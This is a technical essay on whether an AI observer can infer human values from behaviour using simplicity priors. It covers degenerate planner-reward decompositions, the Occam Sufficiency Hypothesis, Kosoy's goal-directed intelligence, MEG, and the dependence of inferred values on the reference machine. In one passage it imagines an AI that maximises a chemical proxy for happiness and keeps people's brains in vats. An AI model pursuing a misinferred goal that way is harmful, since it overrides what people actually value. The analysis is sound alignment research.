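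If the conjecture is true, the universal prior makes the degenerate pairs far more probable than the sensible one. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000 bits, each degenerate pair takes 1,010, and the sensible pair takes 1,200. Each degenerate pair is then 2^(1,200 − 1,010) = 2^190 times (a 58-digit number) as probable as the sensible pair.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the three arguments may show that the sensible pair is complex, but they don't show that it is more complex than the simplest way of generating the policy, as the conjecture requires. That simplest way will also be complex, because the policy comes from a huge, messy neural network that has to cope with an extremely varied world.

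The alternative, which Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is compatible with this. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for π applies the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. The indifferent pair has to include a program for π, so it contains the sensible pair, plus a few lines that discard the distinction between values and planning. A search that tried programs in order of length would therefore find the sensible pair first.

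In the numerical example, the sensible pair would now take 1,000 bits, while the degenerate pairs would still take 1,010. The prior would favour the sensible pair over each degenerate pair by 2^10 to 1, or about 1,000 to 1.

Kokotajlo also answers the argument about information. A pair does contain more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, because each specifies details that the policy leaves open. Similarly, the description "a thousand nines in a row" is much shorter than the number written out, even though it also shows how to spell "thousand". The long failure of philosophers and economists is weak evidence about what a search through all possible programs in order of length would find, because they were not doing such a search.

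These replies succeed against the arguments as Kokotajlo presents them. But the hypothesis has to be true within a very narrow margin. If specifying the sensible pair takes 50 bits more than generating the policy, about six letters of ordinary text, then the pair takes 1,050 bits. That is 40 bits more than each degenerate pair, which makes it about a trillion (2^40) times less probable under the prior. The degenerate pairs are therefore favoured if dividing the policy into values and planning takes even a little more code than "ignore the reward function", so the conjecture doesn't need human biases to add a vast amount of information.

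### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's other main objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions C and laws L, where applying the laws to the initial conditions produces all the events E:

L(C) = E

This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with the single law "then E happens", or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Each is at most slightly longer than the simplest way to produce E, for the same reason as in Proposition 7. Physics is also complex, and physicists haven't finished working out its laws either. Kokotajlo says that if the argument shows that Occam's razor can't find human values, it should also show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

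A machine that adopts the law "then E happens", where E is what actually happened, can answer counterfactual questions wrongly. Suppose someone asks it whether nuclear weapons would have been launched if the launch codes had been posted on the internet. The machine changes the initial conditions, keeps the law, and finds that E would have happened anyway, so it concludes that posting the codes would have been harmless.

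Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 attempt to learn planners from data, accepts much of the parallel but draws a different conclusion. Occam's razor is good enough for predicting behaviour, as it is for predicting physical events, because prediction doesn't require dividing anything into parts. Only counterfactual questions require that, and Shah doubts that simplicity alone would produce a division of physics that could answer them. If it did, Shah would expect this to be because the universe really runs on a simple rule that stays the same whatever the starting point, but would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads really drove everything they did.

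Kokotajlo replies that physicists want to answer counterfactual questions as well as predict, so they would still look for laws even if they knew everything that would ever happen. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks physics is only prediction, but physicists have two advantages that observers of human behaviour lack.

One participant in the discussion pointed out that laws of physics apply repeatedly. They take the state of the world at each moment as input and give the state at the next moment as output, so a single history provides an enormous number of examples of what the laws do. If we require laws to be rules of this kind, "then E happens" no longer qualifies. A planner, by contrast, takes a whole reward function as its input. An observer sees the policy the planner produces from one unknown reward function, but never what it would produce from another.

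Physicists also have the advantage that they can often test a counterfactual by changing the starting conditions and watching what happens. An observer can't change someone's values without also changing how they plan, except perhaps in a setting such as a game, where it can set the players' goals in advance.

The physics parallel shows that Proposition 7 is weak evidence by itself, since a similar result holds wherever people explain one thing by combining two others. The parallel also applies to Proposition 8, because any physical theory has a twin with two changes that cancel out, and the twin is as harmless as the angel theory. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the argument about values, and Armstrong as a sign that values differ from physics. Armstrong has the better case, because an observer that acts for someone uses the reward function without the planner,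 so the minus signs no longer cancel.

### Biases and zipped files

Armstrong agreed with Kokotajlo that the claim about the degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the claim that the sensible pair is longer. Armstrong defended the second claim by comparing the pairs to compressed files. Suppose one file unzips to a picture, and another unzips to the same picture plus a second, very detailed one. If both files are as small as possible, and the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file with two pictures must be larger. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the extra picture stands for the list of all the person's biases, which the sensible pair can produce and the degenerate pairs can't.

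Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the biases are not independent of the policy, because the shortest program for the policy already contains them. The two files would then be about the same size. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy, but said that someone would have to show it, and that the fact that nobody had found one was evidence against it.

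A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity makes it clearer what they disagree about. The chain rule, as *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) states it, is

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x) + O(log K(x, y))

where K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Let x be the policy and y the sensible pair. Since the pair determines the policy, K(x, y) is about the same as the length of the pair alone. So the sensible pair is longer than the policy by about K(pair | policy), the number of bits needed to find the pair once the policy is known. The last term is a correction that grows with the logarithm of the total length. For objects of 1,000 bits it could be around 10 bits, so the rule can't decide a contest as close as the one Kokotajlo imagines. But it can distinguish that case from one in which the sensible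 pair is 200 bits longer.

It also shows why the failure to find a simple construction is weaker evidence than Armstrong suggests. If the hypothesis is true, a short program could search for the construction by running every 1,000-bit program in parallel until one produces a pair that fits the policy. Describing this search takes few bits, plus a few more to pick the right pair if several programs succeed. But no computer could ever run all 2^1,000 programs. A construction can therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity even though philosophers, economists or computers could not have found it.

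Armstrong later restated the argument more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so no amount of behaviour is enough to infer them. One commenter doubted this because behaviour also contains much detail unrelated to what a person believes or wants. Armstrong answered that "people are always fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

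The sentence is short, but the explanation also has to specify what people want, including a wish that accounts for every slip they make. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a friend who gets drunk and knocks over someone's dresser. If the friend is always rational, they must have wanted the dresser to fall over. A reward function that includes all such wishes has to contain the whole policy in some form, so the explanation is about as long as the policy. Armstrong and Kokotajlo were arguing about whether a sensible pair is any longer than that.

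Shah offers a different reason to expect that the sensible pair won't be the simplest. Many ways of dividing a policy into a planner and a reward function probably have about the same complexity as the sensible one. If there are N of these, the sensible one has about a 1 in N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo replies that Occam's razor doesn't choose at random. Adding a pointless twist to a theory produces one of similar complexity that is always a little longer, so a search in order of length will find the original first. This is right about twists, since one that adds 10 bits makes a pair about 1,000 times less probable. But it supports the sensible pair only if that pair is the original and the others are the twists, and the reply gives no reason to think so.

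### Where planning ends and values begin

Kokotajlo thinks the argument for Conjecture 9 is weak, but also suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient. One reason involves strange programs that reach a person's policy by simulating other universes. A more ordinary reason is that the simplest program for someone's behaviour probably won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It will have many components, perhaps of kinds that psychology hasn't yet named. People will then have to decide which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. Kokotajlo thinks this may be a philosophical dispute about what rationality is, which no measure of program length can settle.

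Armstrong gives an example in which knowing an agent's whole program, even a tiny one, doesn't reveal its values. The agent's entire program is to press one button repeatedly, change to another button when someone else presses a switch, and change back when they press the switch again. The agent could want to press its original button, in which case the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. It could want to press the other button, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or it could always do what it wants, with the switch changing what that is. Nothing in the program favours one of these accounts.

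If the shortest program for human behaviour is like this, the sensible pair needs extra bits to mark which parts count as values. With a margin of about 10 bits, those extra bits would probably make the degenerate pairs simpler than the sensible one. This seems a better reason to believe Conjecture 9 than any of the three original arguments, because it doesn't depend on how complicated people are.

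Kokotajlo also describes a case in which Occam's razor seems to work. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective charities. We could suppose that they do care and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or we could suppose that they want other people, and themselves, to believe they care. The second explanation is much simpler. If we conclude from this that the person doesn't really care, we are using something like Occam's razor to infer their values. But we might instead think the more complicated explanation is true and the person does care, in which case choosing the simpler one would be a mistake. Kokotajlo finds the case inconclusive. Most people who found the simpler explanation convincing would also be relying on what they know about human vanity.

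### Measuring simplicity differently

Kokotajlo suggests that a speed prior, which also penalises long running times, would suit the finite minds of real people better than one based on length alone. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this. One measure that they discuss is

Kt(p, R) = length of p + length of R + log(running time)

with lengths in bits and the logarithm to base 2, minimised over all the programs that compute p and R. The indifferent pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner is slower, because it checks the reward of every action, and each check runs the policy again. With k actions this multiplies the running time by about k and adds log₂ k to the total, which is 1 bit for two actions and 10 bits for a thousand. Armstrong and Mindermann remove even this cost by letting the planner read the source code of the reward function. When the planner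 recognises code of the form "give 1 if the action is the one π prescribes", it runs π once and returns the answer.

The degenerate pairs are still close to the best under a speed prior. Kokotajlo accepts this but points out that the sensible pair could be the best. People have to act in real time, and a planner that uses mental shortcuts to pursue fairly simple goals might be both short and fast. The speed prior changes which pairs are likely to do well, but we still lack a comparison of the sensible pair with the degenerate ones.

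Requiring only the reward function to be simple doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because its reward function is zero, the simplest possible. A commenter on Armstrong's post argues for this requirement on the grounds that an observer doesn't need the planner once it has found the values, so it shouldn't matter if human irrationality takes a lot of code. Requiring only the planner to be simple leads to the greedy pair.

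Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but other degenerate pairs would meet the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest one that treats some states as the indifferent pair does and the rest as the greedy pair does. In the café example, the planner could always stay when at the café, whatever the reward function, and pick the highest immediate reward when at home. The reward function could give 1 for moving from home to the café and 0 for everything else. This pair fits the person's behaviour. An observer that maximised this reward function would send the person back and forth for ever, because only leaving home is rewarded. The person's regret would be 9 or 10.

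An observer could also exclude bad pairs one by one. In reply to Kokotajlo, Armstrong estimated that two bits would exclude the degenerate pairs, but he expected almost equally degenerate ones to replace them. Excluding everything simpler than the sensible pair would in effect mean specifying the sensible pair by hand. In the example with a gap of 200 bits, there could be up to about 2^200 shorter pairs to exclude.

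The commenter who wanted only the reward function to be simple thinks this is too pessimistic, because one ordinary observation can exclude many reward functions. Someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab themselves. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that making the sandwich was not a mistake. An anti-rational planner that wanted to harm itself would also have made the sandwich.

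### What would settle the question

Propositions 7 and 8 are proved, but nobody has proved Conjecture 9 or the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Neither can be tested directly, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

Researchers could gather indirect evidence by trying to compress records of human behaviour. They could look for the shortest programs that reproduce the records, counting the bits needed to correct any errors, and then examine how these programs work. If the best programs repeatedly contained one part that people recognised as values and another that they recognised as planning, the hypothesis would become more plausible. The conjecture would become more plausible if the best programs had no such parts, or could be divided in several equally good ways. Results so far are mixed, since Jha and colleagues' goal-free programs did well on scripted behaviour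 but fell far short of people on some tasks with a clear goal.

Economists have evidence that dividing behaviour into preferences and planning can capture something real. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study in which a model fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how behaviour would change in the treatment group. But the researchers who build such models assume a particular planner from the start, and Rawat and Rust conclude that strong assumptions about rewards and beliefs are unavoidable and hard to verify. So the success of these models supports the assumptions behind them, but provides little evidence about what an observer with only a preference for short programs would find.

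People's ability to read one another is also hard to interpret. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Armstrong says the division into values and biases seems simple given those assumptions but is complex without them. Kokotajlo agrees that it is complex without them, but repeats that it might still be the simplest way to generate the policy.

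A more practical test is how much help an observer needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which designers label a few examples, such as an instance of anchoring as a bias, and need few other assumptions. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so twenty labels could not make up for a gap of 190 bits. If an observer with only the universal prior and full knowledge of the policy could find sensible values from twenty labels, the gap would have to be small. Success by an AI system trained on human writing would be less informative, because such a system has already learned many of the assumptions people use to understand each other.

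## Counting how hard a goal is to achieve

If a chess player regularly beats grandmasters, we can reasonably conclude that they want to win, because few ways of choosing moves would win so often. The goal "anything is fine" is simpler and also fits every move, but it would have fitted any other moves too. A prior based only on description length ignores this difference. To account for it, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes that a goal explains an agent's behaviour only if the goal is simple and few simple policies achieve it as well as the agent does.

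### A rule for weighing goals

*PreDCA vanessa kosoy's alignment protocol*, a post by an author who writes as carado, gives the resulting rule for an agent with policy π:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U as π)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The numerator is the usual prior weight of the utility function U. Dividing by the chance of matching the agent by luck raises the weight of goals that are hard to achieve. (The post glosses this chance as that of a random policy doing worse, but the formula counts policies that do at least as well, as the argument requires.)

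*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of someone who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Their goal could be to pick exactly that list, in that order, or to "pick red things". Suppose the basket holds 16 items, of which only these four are red. There are 43,680 ways to pick four items in order, and 24 of them take the four red ones, so the chance of picking all four by luck is 1 in 1,820. If "pick red things" takes 5 bits to write down, its weight is 1,820 / 2^5, or about 57. The chance of picking the exact list is 1 in 43,680, but the list takes about 15.4 bits to write down, so its weight is about 1.

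The four items are also in alphabetical order. Adding this to the goal makes it 24 times harder to achieve by luck, which raises its weight only if "in alphabetical order" takes fewer than 4.6 bits to specify.

The rule resembles Bayes' rule with an unusual likelihood. Suppose an agent with goal U picks at random among all the policies that meet a certain standard, as measured by U. The fewer such policies there are, the more likely the agent is to pick the one we observed. The likelihood is unusual because the observer sets the standard separately for each goal, at the level the agent actually reached.

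### Which random policies?

Suppose an agent plays a difficult game. The goal "win the game" takes 20 bits to describe, and a random policy has probability 2^(−60) of winning as often as the agent. The weight of this goal is therefore 2^(−20) / 2^(−60) = 2^40.

The shortest program for the agent's whole policy takes 300 bits, so the goal "do exactly what this agent does" also takes about 300 bits. The goal's weight depends on how the observer draws random policies. Suppose the observer draws them by simplicity, giving a policy of n bits a probability of about 2^(−n). The probability of drawing this agent's policy is then 2^(−300), so the goal's weight is 2^(−300) / 2^(−300) = 1, and "win the game" is about a trillion times as probable as this goal.

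Suppose instead that the agent makes 1,000 choices between two actions and that the observer considers every sequence of choices equally likely. The chance of copying the agent by luck is now 2^(−1,000), and the weight of the copying goal is 2^(−300) / 2^(−1,000) = 2^700. "Win the game" would have a greater weight only if tossing a coin for every move had a chance below 2^(−720) of winning as often as the agent.

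A commenter on carado's post objected that if a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the rule seems to conclude that their goal is to act exactly as that brain would. Another commenter argued that the problem doesn't depend on the number of bits, because with N actions to choose from, specifying one more adds one symbol to the goal's program but divides the chance of a match by N. But a symbol that picks out one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, so the two effects cancel. The copying goal gains only when a short program generates a long sequence of actions, as 300 bits generate 1,000 choices here.

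Making simpler policies more likely to be drawn solves the problem, as the second commenter points out. Any regularity that shortens the description of the copying goal also makes the agent's policy more likely to be drawn.

### The degenerate pairs

We now test the rule on the reward functions from the three degenerate pairs, which were always close to the shortest explanation when we counted only length. In the table, we assume that the zero reward function takes 5 bits and "lose the game" takes 22.

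| Goal | Length in bits | Chance that a random policy does at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the game | 20 | 2^(−60) | 2^40 |
| Nothing matters (indifferent pair) | 5 | 1 | 2^(−5) |
| Do exactly what this agent does (greedy pair) | 300 | 2^(−300) | 1 |
| Avoid doing what this agent does (anti-greedy pair) | 300 | 1 | 2^(−300) |
| Lose the game | 22 | About 1 | 2^(−22) |

The rule rejects all three. It also separates opposite goals, which are almost tied under Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 8. It can do this because it has no planner. A planner-reward pair can fit any failure with a planner that plans badly, or even one that plans to fail. Under Kosoy's rule, a goal gains weight only to the extent that the agent achieves it better than most simple policies would.

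This method assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, which behaviour alone cannot establish. A café-lover who always forgets to leave home reaches the café no more often than someone following any other policy, so the goal of being at the café gains no support. The goal of staying at home does, so the observer mistakes forgetfulness for a wish to stay home, as it would with the greedy pair.

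The rule also requires behaviour that is hard to produce. The original café example has only four policies. If the observer considers them equally likely, the café goal's weight can rise by at most a factor of 4. If the café goal is 2 or more bits longer than the zero reward function, the observer will think it more likely that the person wants nothing.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's underlying measure is goal-directed intelligence, written g. A policy π has a g of at least n if there is a goal U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, by that goal and those beliefs, satisfies

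C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + n

C measures complexity, and D measures, in bits, how far the agent's beliefs depart from a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple environments. Without D, we could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent expects every other action to lead to disaster.

Suppose for now that C is length alone and that the agent holds the standard beliefs. If the shortest policy that wins as often as our game-player takes 60 bits, then the goal of winning gives the player a g of 60 − 20 = 40, which is also the exponent of the goal's weight. Of the 300 bits in the player's policy, 20 describe the goal, 40 supply the skill to achieve it, and the other 240 describe a style of play that doesn't affect the results. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, suggests reading g as roughly the number of bits in a policy that contribute to its agency.

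The copying goal gives a g of about 300 − 300 = 0. Complicated behaviour is not enough for a high g either. A list of 1,000 coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but it probably doesn't achieve any short goal unusually well. Kosoy conjectures that random processes rarely produce policies with a high g.

### Charging for computation

Length alone causes a problem here. "Find the best policy for U and follow it" is itself a short program. If the agent's beliefs are computable, and c is the length of the instructions for planning, then

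K(best policy for U) ≤ K(U) + K(beliefs) + c

Once we count the beliefs, a goal can therefore be at most about c bits simpler than the policy that best achieves it. In the game example, an observer could find a winning policy with 20 bits for the goal and, say, 40 bits for a program that tries every possible line of play. No goal could then have a weight above 2^40, however difficult the game, so noughts and crosses and chess would have the same upper limit on g.

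The bounded version of g solves this by including computation as well as length in C. Kosoy represents a policy as a circuit that a program builds, and C is a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory needed to build the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it. C uses the logarithms of the times, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to C as writing out n bits in the program.

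Suppose that trying every line of play takes 2^200 steps. If each doubling of the running time adds 1 bit, the exhaustive planner's total is now 60 + 200 = 260 bits. If the policy with the lowest total that wins as often is a faster program with a total of 150 bits, and the goal still takes 20 bits, then g is 150 - 20 = 130. A game that is harder to play well can now give a higher g. The exact value depends on how many bits are added for time and memory, which someone has to choose.

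The unbounded version uses Kolmogorov complexity for C and the universal prior for ζ₀. Kosoy at first thought this version made no sense, for the reason above, but then noticed an exception. No program can compute the universal prior, so no program can find the policy that is best under it. AIXI, which follows that policy by definition, has infinite g. Kosoy finds that computable policies can have arbitrarily high g, but the g of each one can exceed the policy's length by at most a constant.

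A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that this exception doesn't help much with agents that could exist. A program can imitate AIXI by searching for a large but finite number of steps. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as a tower of ten 10s, each the exponent of the one below. A program that searched for that many steps could therefore achieve its goal extremely well and still have a low g. Kosoy agreed, and regards the unbounded version as a toy model.

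In both versions, switching programming languages changes g by at most a constant, but a g of 40 means little if that constant could be 50. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be stable only for agents with a very high g, and remarks that there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock. In the unbounded version, no computer can calculate g exactly, so an AI using the rule would have to make increasingly well-informed guesses.

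### Do intelligent agents have well-defined goals?

Armstrong argues that an observer cannot deduce preferences from behaviour alone. Kosoy conjectured, in opposition, that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. Suppose that a policy has a g of at least n for each of two goals. According to the conjecture, if n is large enough, the best policy for the second goal achieves the first almost as well as possible. An observer could then act on either goal with little regret.

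Kosoy later said that the formal statement was probably false, though another version might work. This research programme is therefore not yet an answer to Armstrong.

One reader objected that even a true version would not let an observer infer the agent's utility function, because two different utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that is good by the agent's utility function, whether or not the observer can identify it. If the agent behaves perfectly, the observer can copy it. Kosoy hopes to extend this to an agent that does as well as possible with limited computing power, so that an observer with more computing power could achieve the same goal better.

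That reply is fair, but an observer more capable than the agent will have choices the agent never had. Two goals that imply the same actions for the agent may imply different ones when the observer faces those choices.

This difficulty appears in a stronger conjecture from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two computable utility functions, then close to any given history, one must be a rescaled version of the other, plus a constant. A commenter asked about changing the utility of something far from anything the agent does. In Go, for example, scoring a strange lost position at −1.01 instead of −1 should not affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false and gave a simple counterexample. Suppose the agent never takes a certain action, and we change the utility of everything that follows that action to zero, the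 lowest possible value. The agent still has no reason to take it, so its best policy stays the same.

For example, suppose someone never goes into the park because they see nothing there worth the trip. Their behaviour fits their actual goal, but it also fits a goal that assigns zero value to every history in which they enter the park. An observer that knows of a wonderful café at the far end of the park should take them there if they have the first goal and keep them away if they have the second. Only the prior favours the first goal, because the second needs extra bits to describe the exception.

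Another commenter constructed two utility functions that are not rescaled versions of each other but both make it best to repeat one action forever. That policy's simplicity gives it a low g, so the example doesn't show that highly intelligent agents have the same problem, though the commenter suspects they do.

### When intelligence is finite

Kosoy also raises a difficulty for any observer that tries to achieve the agent's goal better than the agent does. The observer can probably infer the goal accurately only as g becomes very large. But an agent with an infinite g already achieves its goal perfectly, so the observer cannot improve on it. For an agent with a finite g, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

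The rule excludes the degenerate pairs, but an observer using it can still mistake a bias for a value. Suppose that our game-player has a bad habit, such as bringing the queen out too early in chess. "Win the game" takes 20 bits, and "win the game while bringing the queen out early" takes, say, 30 bits. If the habit also adds 10 bits to a policy, the chance that a random policy does as well falls from 2^(−60) to 2^(−70). The weight of the second goal is then 2^(−30) / 2^(−70) = 2^40, the same as the first. If winning as often with this handicap takes extra skill, fewer simple policies will manage it, and the wrong goal will get more weight than the right one. An observer that adopted the wrong goal would also bring the queen out early and lose games it could have won.

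Kosoy argues that irrational behaviour usually isn't part of a person's preferences, because people tend to change it when they learn about it. This argument helps if the observer knows the player's whole policy, including what the player would do after hearing that the habit loses games. If the player would drop the habit, a goal that includes it fits the policy less well. Some players would keep the habit anyway, and the observer still can't tell whether they enjoy playing that way or are merely stubborn.

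Kosoy suspects that an observer could resolve the remaining ambiguity by choosing either arbitrarily or cautiously among the goals that fit. In the chess example, though, an arbitrary choice could lose games.

A commenter on carado's post describes a related problem with simple substitutes for what people value. Happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain is probably easier to specify than what people would mean by happiness if they were much wiser, and an ordinary person's behaviour may promote both about equally well. If the chemical measure is 100 bits shorter and the chances are equal, the rule favours it by 2^100 to 1. An AI that maximised this measure might keep everyone's brain in a vat.

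Kosoy suggests that the observer could outperform an agent with a very high g if it had extra actions, more information or faster computers. She prefers faster computers, because better sensors and controls alone would leave the observer no better at thinking than the person it serves. Her idea is that both agents approach perfect behaviour as they compute for longer, but the observer does so faster.

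### Comparing the complexity of behaviour and goal

The post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* reaches almost the same measure by a different route. The telos margin compares the length of an agent's behaviour with the length of the simplest goal that the behaviour is optimal for. To prevent the zero utility function from winning, the goal's length includes the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's policy from all those that are optimal for the goal. Leaving out a constant for converting between the two descriptions,

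telos margin = K(policy) − K(goal) − bits needed to pick out the policy

Suppose our game-player is optimal. Its policy takes 300 bits to describe and its goal takes 20. A randomly drawn policy is optimal with probability 2^(−60), so picking out this policy from the optimal ones takes another 300 − 60 = 240 bits. The margin is 300 − 20 − 240 = 40, which equals the exponent in Kosoy's rule. For the zero utility function, the margin is 300 − 5 − 300 = −5, which also equals the exponent. The two measures match for any optimal agent because the length of the policy cancels out. Kosoy's rule also applies to agents that are not optimal.

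In the post's examples, a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible has an enormous telos margin, because it responds flexibly to every obstacle while pursuing a very simple goal. A pocket calculator has almost none, because the goal of giving the right answer is as complex as the behaviour. People fall in between. The calculator's score seems right, but the paperclip machine's score has the problem described earlier. If the machine works by trying every possible plan, its program is short however flexible its behaviour looks, so this measure also needs to penalise computation.

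If people are somewhere in between, Kosoy's rule may not determine their goals very precisely. Kosoy thinks the objection that people have no utility functions is confused, because asking whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. This is a reason to model people as having utility functions, but it doesn't show that their behaviour is goal-directed enough for an observer to recover their values.

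### Measuring goals by prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that researchers can calculate in small environments. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. For each level of success at the goal, they find the policy that reaches that level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. In ordinary decision problems, these policies follow a version of the exponential rule with different amounts of noise. MEG uses the one that best predicts the agent. If the agent chooses among k actions at each step, then

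MEG = the expected sum over all steps of [ln(probability the model gives to the agent's action) − ln(1/k)]

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts its choice with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

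A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because MEG allows for agents that pursue the opposite of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. Without such a change, MEG gives a goal and its opposite the same score.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a corner while the wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They first made the agent act at random more and more often, and its MEG fell towards zero, both for the true goal and for the best-fitting goal found with a small neural network. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. MEG for the true goal fell because more policies now scored well on it, but MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest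 target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

An observer that used MEG to choose a goal would therefore have picked one that was too narrow. Similarly, someone who likes every café in town but always goes to the nearest may look as if they like only that one. If that café closed, an observer that had inferred the narrower goal would see no point in taking them to another.

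MEG does not penalise complicated goals. The researcher decides which variables a goal may depend on, such as the agent's position, and leaves out its actions. If goals could depend on actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. If the agent cares about something the researcher didn't include, its score can be misleadingly low. Scores also depend on the situations the agent gets into, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could change the environment and see which goals still predict the agent's behaviour, since a goal that only happened to fit before may then fail.

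## How the universal prior itself can mislead

Every program length in the last three sections depends on the reference machine, which is the programming language the observer uses to measure length. Switching machines does little harm to prediction, but it can reverse an observer's conclusion about what someone values.

### Two languages, two goals

Suppose two observers with universal priors watch the same person leave home for the café and stay there. The first measures the lengths of goals in an ordinary language, in which "end each step at the café" takes 10 bits and "end each step anywhere but home" takes 14. The second uses a language designed for robots that must keep out of certain rooms. This language has a short command for "anywhere but", so the goal of avoiding home takes 9 bits and the goal of being at the café takes 15.

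| | Odds before the park opens | Odds after the person spends 20 steps in the park |
|---|---|---|
| First language | 16 to 1 for the café | 65,536 to 1 for avoiding home |
| Second language | 64 to 1 for avoiding home | About 67 million to 1 for avoiding home |

Before the park opens, both goals imply the same actions, so the observers agree about everything the person will do, and their odds between the goals don't change. But they would treat the person differently. Suppose the observers face the earlier choice between paying to keep the café open and moving the person to the park for good. The first observer expects the person to lose 9.4 from the move, and the second expects a loss of 0.15. If the payment is equivalent to a loss of 1, the first observer pays and the second doesn't.

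Once the person starts spending time in the park, each step there doubles the odds, in both languages, that the person's goal is to avoid home. The two observers' odds always differ by a factor of 1,024, but after 20 steps both are practically certain of the same goal.

This kind of convergence is the usual reply to the complaint that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Another complaint is that no computer can calculate the prior, and the usual reply is that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the two replies are in tension, because the approximations do not always converge.

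### Reasonable languages

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem about degenerate pairs is false in some languages. They describe a contrived language in which the program "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program.

To exclude such languages, they consider four conversions. Three turn a pair into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair for the same policy, and the fourth reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function. The F-complexity of a language L is the most that any of these conversions can add to the length of any pair:

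F-complexity of L = the largest value of K_L(converted pair) − K_L(original pair)

A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c. If the sensible pair takes 1 bit in the contrived language and the indifferent pair takes a million bits, that language's F-complexity is at least 999,999. For a language to count as reasonable, Armstrong and Mindermann say only that c should seem "intuitively low enough", without giving a threshold.

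By definition, a c-reasonable language can make the sensible pair at most c bits shorter than a degenerate pair or the pair with the opposite values. If c is 10, the prior can favour the sensible pair over each of these by at most 1,024 to 1. Someone could design a language that favours it more strongly, but they would already need to know which pair is correct. The interpreter for the contrived language has to contain the sensible pair, because it turns "0" into that pair, and the designer could just as easily have used "0" for the pair with the opposite values.

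The choice between ordinary languages may matter too. In the example used to illustrate Kokotajlo's hypothesis, the sensible pair is only 10 bits shorter than the degenerate pairs. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, compares how long a program for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, has to be in different languages. The lengths vary widely, including 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, a range of 720 bits. Most of such a difference would probably affect all the pairs equally, but if even a small part did not, it could change which pair is shortest.

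### Agents with bad universal priors

An agent that acts on a bad universal prior can do badly for ever, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Choose any policy π that a program can carry out, such as "do nothing". Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent does anything else. Then mix the two:

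ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

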